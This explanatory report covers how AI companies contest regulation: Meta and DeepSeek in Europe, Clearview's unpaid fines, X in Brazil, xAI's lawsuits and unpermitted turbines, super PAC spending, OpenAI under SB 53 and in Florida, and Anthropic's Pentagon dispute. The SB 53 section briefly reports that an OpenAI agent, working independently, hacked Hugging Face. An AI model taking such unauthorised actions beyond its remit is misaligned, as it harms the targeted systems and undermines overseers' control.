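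OpenAI got much of what it wanted. In 2022 it had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and the final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of classing them all as high-risk. But France, Germany and Italy had also pressed for lighter rules in late 2023, partly to protect European start-ups, so Altman's short-lived threat probably explains little of the result. OpenAI stayed in the EU and later signed both codes.

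Meta went further and withheld its multimodal models from the EU after a dispute about privacy law. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, asked the company to delay training its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta agreed to wait. In July it said it would keep its next multimodal models out of the EU, and blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation.

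When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it did not license the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based there. Text-only versions remained available, and Europeans could still use products that others had built with the multimodal ones. The models were free, so Meta lost no sales of them by excluding European developers. Those developers had to find alternatives or do without, although they had no part in the dispute.

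The disagreement over training data ended in a compromise. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on when a company could train on personal data without asking for consent. Meta added clearer notices and made it easier for users to object, and in May 2025 the Irish regulator let the training proceed. *EU Loosens AI Regulations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats Meta's decision to resume training as a response to a wider loosening of European rules. Critics accused the EU of appeasing American AI companies and the Trump administration, but Virkkunen denied the accusation.

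The political mood may have helped Meta, but the privacy law had not changed, and Meta had made concessions to the regulator. The compromise did not bring back everything Meta had withheld. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of multimodal models released in April 2025, still excluded developers based in the EU. European regulators had not ordered Meta to release anything and had no obvious way to make it do so.

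### Denying that the law applies

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, applies to companies with no office in Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor people's behavior there. Clearview AI and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek told European authorities that the law did not apply to them.

DeepSeek's chatbot became very popular in January 2025. On January 28 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the company collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer. It replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this "completely insufficient", and on January 30 it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

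DeepSeek had a weak case, since Italians could download its app from Apple's and Google's stores until the day before the order. The app then disappeared from both stores in Italy. The order was less effective at cutting off people who had already installed the app, many of whom could still use the chatbot at first. It also left DeepSeek's models available, because the company publishes their weights. An Italian business could download the weights and run a model on its own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

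OpenAI had responded differently to the same regulator. At the end of March 2023, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and negotiated. It restored access about four weeks later, on April 28, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form people could use to object to training on their data.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. In February 2025 it admitted that it had not sufficiently considered Korean privacy law, appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads. The app returned to Korean stores at the end of April. DeepSeek also cooperated with Italy's competition regulator, which opened a case in June 2025 because the company had not warned users clearly enough that the chatbot could give false answers. The regulator closed the case around the end of the year after DeepSeek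 promised better warnings. DeepSeek's reply to the Garante therefore looks more like a poor first response by a company that had grown very quickly than a settled policy of ignoring foreign law.

Clearview AI has refused to comply with foreign regulators for years. The company copied billions of photographs from the internet and built a facial recognition search engine, which it sells mainly to American police forces. European privacy authorities found that it had collected Europeans' biometric data without a legal basis, and five of them fined it.

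| Country | Date of announcement | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the original order. The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million, and none of the authorities has announced collecting any of it. The Dutch authority also threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and … unenforceable".

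Clearview appealed its British fine, and in October 2023 a tribunal cancelled it because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose activities lay outside the scope of the privacy law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal found that the British regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. Clearview did not object to the Dutch fine when it had the chance, so the Dutch authority considered the decision final.

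A regulator cannot collect even a final fine if the company has no assets in the country and American courts will not enforce it. The Dutch authority therefore began examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A criminal case could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, so they may find it harder to ignore than a fine against their company.

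Clearview has been more willing to compromise in the United States, where courts can seize its assets. In 2022 it settled a case under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. Clearview presumably disliked the Illinois law as well as European law, but defying an American court would have cost it more.

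### X and the Brazilian Supreme Court

X, which had more than 20 million users in Brazil, openly defied the country's Supreme Court. xAI did not buy X until March 2025, but Elon Musk already controlled both companies. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to block accounts as part of investigations into disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions. Musk said the orders were illegal censorship and required X to silence political opponents in secret. The court said X had to obey Brazilian law in Brazil and could appeal if it disagreed.

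On August 17, 2024, X closed its Brazilian office, claiming that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law requires a company like X to have a representative in the country, and Moraes gave it 24 hours to name a new one. When X did not, he ordered internet providers on August 30 to block the network until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and named a representative. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, almost $9,000, for anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the block. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension on September 2.

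Closing the office had left X with fewer assets that Moraes could reach, so he turned to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. He treated the two businesses as part of one economic group and froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts. Starlink objected that it had nothing to do with X's dispute and at first told the telecommunications regulator that it would not block X until it got its money back. But it had about 250,000 customers in Brazil and needed a licence to serve them. On September 3 it agreed to block X while continuing to challenge the freeze.

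Many Brazilian lawyers thought that Moraes had gone too far by holding Starlink responsible for X, since the companies had different shareholders, and by threatening ordinary users with large fines. But the measures brought in 18.35 million reais, a little over $3 million, which he had transferred to the government from the two companies' accounts on September 13. About 11 million reais came from Starlink.

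X briefly came back on September 18, after it switched to servers that were harder for internet providers to block. The company called this inadvertent, but Moraes thought it was deliberate and imposed a fine of 5 million reais a day. Within days X began blocking the accounts and named a legal representative. It then paid its remaining fines, which brought the total to 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. X had to wait several more days because it sent the money to the wrong bank account. Moraes lifted the suspension on October 8.

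The fines alone probably didn't change Musk's mind, since $5 million was a small sum for him. X was also losing users and advertising in one of its largest markets, while rivals such as Bluesky gained millions of new accounts. Moraes could also act against a related company that had money and a licence in Brazil. European authorities have had no comparable leverage over Clearview, which has little business in Europe to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many paying customers in the EU, so ignoring the Commission would be much harder for them than ignoring European privacy regulators has been for Clearview.

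## How do developers resist state and local rules in the United States?

American developers can't escape state law as easily as Clearview has escaped European privacy fines. Many have offices, staff and bank accounts in California, and few could afford to lose its customers. But state laws are easier to overturn than foreign ones. A federal judge can strike down a state law that violates the US Constitution, and Congress can override one with a federal law. Developers have pursued both. Some have also spent heavily on elections or warned that jobs might leave, and xAI has built power plants before getting permits.

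### xAI's lawsuits against California and Colorado

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The statute lists twelve points to cover, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it.

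In December 2025 xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the state's training-data disclosure law (*xAI v. Bonta*). As IAPP explains, the company made claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI argued under the First that the state was forcing it to speak, and under the Fourteenth that the law was too vague for a developer to know what it had to disclose. The Fifth bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. xAI argued that its choice of data was such a secret, and that publishing it would destroy its value by letting rivals copy it.

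The vagueness claim is in tension with the trade secrets claim. If the law doesn't make clear how detailed a summary must be, a developer has some freedom to write one that reveals no trade secrets.

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning. That was not enough, because a company seeking such an order normally has to show that it will probably win. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The company would have done better to identify something about its own data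 that competitors did not know and that even a summary would reveal.

The law firm Jones Walker notes that Bernal found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that AB 2013 was constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the appeal was still pending in spring 2026. An appeal does not by itself suspend the law, so xAI still had to publish its summary.

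On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado over the Colorado AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30. The law would have required developers and users of AI to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Its supporters worried that a biased system could treat thousands of applicants unfairly before anyone noticed.

xAI's free speech argument was more ambitious in this case. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that the company called developing a model an "expressive act". It said Colorado was making it change its training data, and the standing instructions it gives its models, to match the state's views on fairness and race. If a court agreed, Colorado would have to show that its law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test that few laws pass.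 xAI also argued that the law was vague, denied people equal protection and regulated business outside Colorado.

A judge could accept that a chatbot's answers are a form of speech without accepting that every choice made in training a model is protected expression. Colorado was mainly concerned with employers and banks using models to choose between people, and states have long regulated discrimination in those decisions. If every training choice were protected, states would struggle to regulate the design of any model for any purpose.

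On April 24 the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls this the department's first intervention in a case about state AI regulation. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department's complaint alleged that Colorado was compelling and authorising discrimination by race, sex and religion. The Act exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, so in the department's view it allowed some kinds of unequal treatment while banning others.

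A day later, xAI and Colorado's attorney general asked the court to pause the case while lawmakers considered replacing the Act. According to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026), the attorney general promised not to investigate xAI or enforce the law against it in the meantime. xAI got this reprieve from Colorado in 16 days, before any judge had ruled on its arguments. Bernal had refused it a similar one in California. The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the Act once, so the attorney general had little reason to defend a law that might soon be replaced.

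### Election spending and federal preemption

A company that wins in court defeats one state's law, while federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, could remove dozens at once. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

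In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the department has to persuade judges, as it tried to do in Colorado. Developers argue that federal law should preempt state rules because fifty different sets would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. State officials reply that Congress has not passed comparable safeguards, so preemption would remove their rules without replacing them.

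Some in the industry tried to elect a more sympathetic Congress through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned for one national policy instead of state laws. Brockman was paying for this campaign in the year before he and Altman called for shared limits on AI. He could hold both positions if he objected to states making the rules rather than to regulation itself, though the states were the ones regulating AI.

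Meta concentrated on state legislatures. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections through several committees, including one for California alone. State legislative races usually cost far less than congressional races, so the same money can make more difference.

Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. A legislator who proposed a strict law could therefore expect help from one AI company as well as attacks from the backers of others.

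The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, more than on any other candidate. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. He was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, which he lost to Micah Lasher in June.

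Bores's defeat may make other legislators more cautious about sponsoring AI bills. But one crowded primary can't show how many votes the money changed, and Bores got attention on a $20 million scale, which an ordinary state legislator never gets. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His law also survived, since Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it in December 2025.

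Leading the Future was more careful in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million. The Intercept calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed the change to a backlash from voters of both parties. The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group said broke federal disclosure rules.

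Most of the money that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported were defeated. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts these super PACs' combined spending at $250 million. Their overall record looked good because their candidates won all the safe races.

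*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats take control of Congress. From January 2027 a preemption bill will therefore need the cooperation of Democratic leaders, who are likely to want national safeguards in return. Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", because a donation to a safe candidate can still gain the donor access later, and the midterms are little evidence of what Meta's money achieved in the states. But more than a year of campaigning had not produced the federal law that Leading the Future wanted.

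### Threats to leave California

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. That August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation.

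Kwon predicted in his letter that other people would leave, but he did not say that OpenAI would. Wiener answered that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. This is the main weakness of a threat to relocate. A developer could escape a law like SB 1047 only if it stopped serving Californians, much as Meta withheld models from Europe, and OpenAI never suggested doing that.

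Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public a false sense of security. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's importance to the state in mind. But many others, including several prominent Democrats in Congress, had urged him to reject the bill, and there is no evidence that fear of losing OpenAI in particular was the deciding reason for his veto.

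In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if officials blocked the company's plan to reorganise. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the company wanted to change its structure to raise money more easily. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, could have sued to stop the plan because both were responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI said that it had no plans to leave.

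Both attorneys general let the reorganisation proceed in October, after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control. Altman then wrote that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Bonta said OpenAI's concessions included a commitment to remain in California. If executives did discuss moving, that may be partly why Bonta got this commitment, and by making it OpenAI gave up whatever leverage it had. Moving would have been a poor way to escape him, because most of the company's researchers lived around San Francisco and he could have argued that the nonprofit's assets remained under California's protection.

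Companies sometimes move their headquarters out of a state over its laws. In July 2024 Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas, citing a new California law about schools and pupils' gender identity. Both headquarters moved, but California kept the law and both companies continued to do business there.

### xAI's gas turbines

xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It needed more electricity than the local grid could supply at short notice, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and a large plant normally needs an air permit before anyone builds it. The permit sets emission limits and gives neighbours a chance to object.

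In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at the site. xAI had applied for a permit for 15 but had not yet received it. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running, but the group's thermal images suggested that 33 were. The county health department held that turbines on site for less than a year needed no permit. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines.

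xAI repeated the approach a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed turbines to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator also treated them as temporary equipment that could run without a permit. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that rejected this kind of exemption for portable turbines. Drone images published the next month confirmed that xAI was still running turbines there in defiance of EPA rules, as Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, reported.

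The civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary on April 14, 2026. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue when regulators have not, as *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) explains. The NAACP alleged that xAI had installed and operated 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without permits or the best available pollution controls. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware) puts the alleged annual emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

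The number of turbines turned out to be higher. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that emails from regulators showed 59 unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2, so regulators evidently knew about them by then. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black, which helps explain why a civil rights group took up the case.

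The Justice Department again supported xAI, asking Judge Debra Brown to dismiss the NAACP's suit on constitutional grounds. Jones says this argument could also have limited private enforcement of other environmental laws. Brown refused on October 19. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the group's lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). By November 1, Brown had also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

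xAI's defence is stronger for the period before January 2026 than after it. A company that relies on an exemption its local regulator has accepted isn't openly defying anyone, even if a court later finds that the regulator was wrong. Once the EPA had rejected the exemption, xAI had much less reason to think its reading was correct. If Brown rules against it, its conduct will look like a narrow reading that became a plain breach.

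Like Uber, xAI started operating before it argued about permission. It had no large group of users in Southaven to lobby for it, but officials who wanted its investment played a similar role. In January 2026 Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, announced that xAI would spend more than $20 billion in Southaven, the largest private investment in the state's history. Two months later the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines there.

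Building first also limits what a later ruling can achieve. A judge can fine xAI or make it install better pollution controls, but by then the turbines have already powered months of AI training and the neighbours have breathed the exhaust. An ordinary permit process would have decided whether and how the turbines could run before xAI switched them on, but xAI was unwilling to accept the delay while racing other developers.

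### OpenAI's disputed promise under SB 53

The first prominent dispute over whether a developer had kept its promises under SB 53 began in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, such as measures to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long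 periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had.

OpenAI had openly given this explanation in its safety report on the model. But a company that writes its own rule can benefit from unclear wording by choosing the less demanding meaning. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the Midas Project could complain but not sue.

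The argument about autonomy became harder to make in July, after OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face. In Fortune (2026), the Midas Project's founder pointed out that the models involved had operated independently and said they seemed to have reached the framework's highest danger level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought they also seemed to have reached that level in cybersecurity. He noted that the framework then requires OpenAI to have specified safeguards in place before continuing development. The incident involved different models from GPT-5.3-Codex, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in February.

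In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might help prevent a catastrophe, but might also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors. After the hack, the company also had an obvious reason to show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously.

### Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development

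Florida has gone further than California by asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, under a state law against deceptive and unfair business practices. He alleged that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, failed to warn users of its dangers and released it without proper safeguards.

OpenAI first fought over which court should hear Florida's lawsuit. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), the company moved the case to federal court because the complaint referred to a federal law on children's privacy. Florida replied that all its claims arose under state law. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal judge returned the case in September after finding that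 the federal law did not displace the state's claims. Defendants often try to move cases to federal court, and in this case the attempt took up much of the summer.

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. While the lawsuit continues, it would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language and to features that prolong conversations.

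In the motion, Uthmeier used OpenAI's own statements against it, citing the Hugging Face hack, attempted attacks on US government websites and Altman's support for a slower pace of development. The motion says that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him there so that he could not follow the Sirens. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models, though it resumed on October 1.

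An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was willing to work with Florida and other states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). This is a reasonable objection to being the only company that halts development, but a less convincing answer to the claims about children's data, because OpenAI could stop collecting that data without waiting for its competitors.

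OpenAI has no duty to stop unless a judge grants the injunction. If one does, OpenAI could appeal and ask a higher court to suspend the order. Withdrawing ChatGPT from Florida would satisfy the demands about local children, but not an order to stop developing models in California. OpenAI could then argue that a Florida court has no authority over its research in California.

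## Why did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon but obey the Commerce Department?

Florida needs a judge's permission to halt OpenAI's development, but the federal government can often act against a developer without going to court first. It acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. Anthropic objected both times. In February it refused a demand from the Department of Defense, but in June it obeyed an order from the Commerce Department within hours.

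### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin describes the early relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military users than for ordinary customers. It allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack with little or no human control. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with these restrictions in place.

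In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services.

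Amodei explained Anthropic's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not have reassured him. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

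Anthropic's restrictions on the military's use of Claude existed only as contract terms. The company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use, so if it gave up those terms, it would have no other way to object.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and every other federal agency from working with it. Or he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

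These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was essential. Amodei refused the demand on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto

Hegseth told Amodei that suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier added its own limits, private companies would decide part of what the military could do.

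A usage restriction can also cause trouble during an operation. An officer may have minutes to decide whether surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance, a question lawyers could argue about for weeks. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had assured the department, before it punished Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use.

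This is a good argument for buying AI from another company, which Anthropic agreed the department could do, but a weaker one for treating Anthropic as a security threat. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, tried to make the security case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether an essential system will work when the military needs it. His point is strongest while the military still depends on Claude, and much weaker once it has a replacement.

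### Trump's ban and Hegseth's designations

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

Hegseth posted his own announcement about an hour later. He said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

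The formal designations came on March 3 and were much narrower. Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives him a similar power. According to Lawfare, the 2018 law normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, while section 3252 requires neither. Hegseth avoided the wait by using an exception for urgent threats. No American company was known to have received either designation before.

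The State Department, the Treasury, several other agencies and parts of the Commerce Department quickly began removing Claude after Trump's ban. The Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to stop using it.

Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations. He emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By then the department had an alternative, because OpenAI had announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

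### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's other claims went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. It suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252, but left the department free to stop using Claude and change suppliers. The government appealed in April without asking for an emergency suspension of her order. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

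Anthropic did less well in Washington, where three D.C. Circuit judges refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. The court's *Order* (2026) does not decide whether Hegseth acted lawfully. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. They agreed that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they expedited the case.

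The refusal let the department keep removing Claude despite Lin's injunction. But the designation covered only work for the department, so its contractors could use Claude for other customers.

At the May hearing, two judges worried more about Claude's unpredictability than about Anthropic's intentions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice by the company and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government". On June 3, the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic then filed a second challenge as a precaution.

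In her final judgment on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, a company making this claim must show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without that speech.

The department's documents helped Anthropic with the first step. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. Lin did not believe this, because the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and there was no record of anyone there calling Anthropic a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

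She also found that Hegseth had misused section 3252. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company.

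The procedure was faulty too. The government punished Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond, which violated the Fifth Amendment. The law required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the department's record did not show which alternatives it had considered. Michael did not write his memo until March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions.

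Lin's order protected Anthropic from a government-wide punishment but did not give the company its contract back. She said the department was free to choose its AI supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for the agencies that had done nothing or had only paused their use of Claude.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continuing to use Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might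 shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

The judges disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the judges also considered different dangers. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product and found none. Katsas worried that a model built by a company with strong objections to some military uses might fail at a bad moment, whatever the company intended.

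Katsas's concern is a sensible reason for a military buyer to avoid Claude. It doesn't explain as well why the department needed a national security designation, when it could have let the contract end and told its contractors to use another model on military work. His reasoning might also let the department treat any supplier that restricts the use of its product as a risk. Anthropic made a similar point in October when it asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

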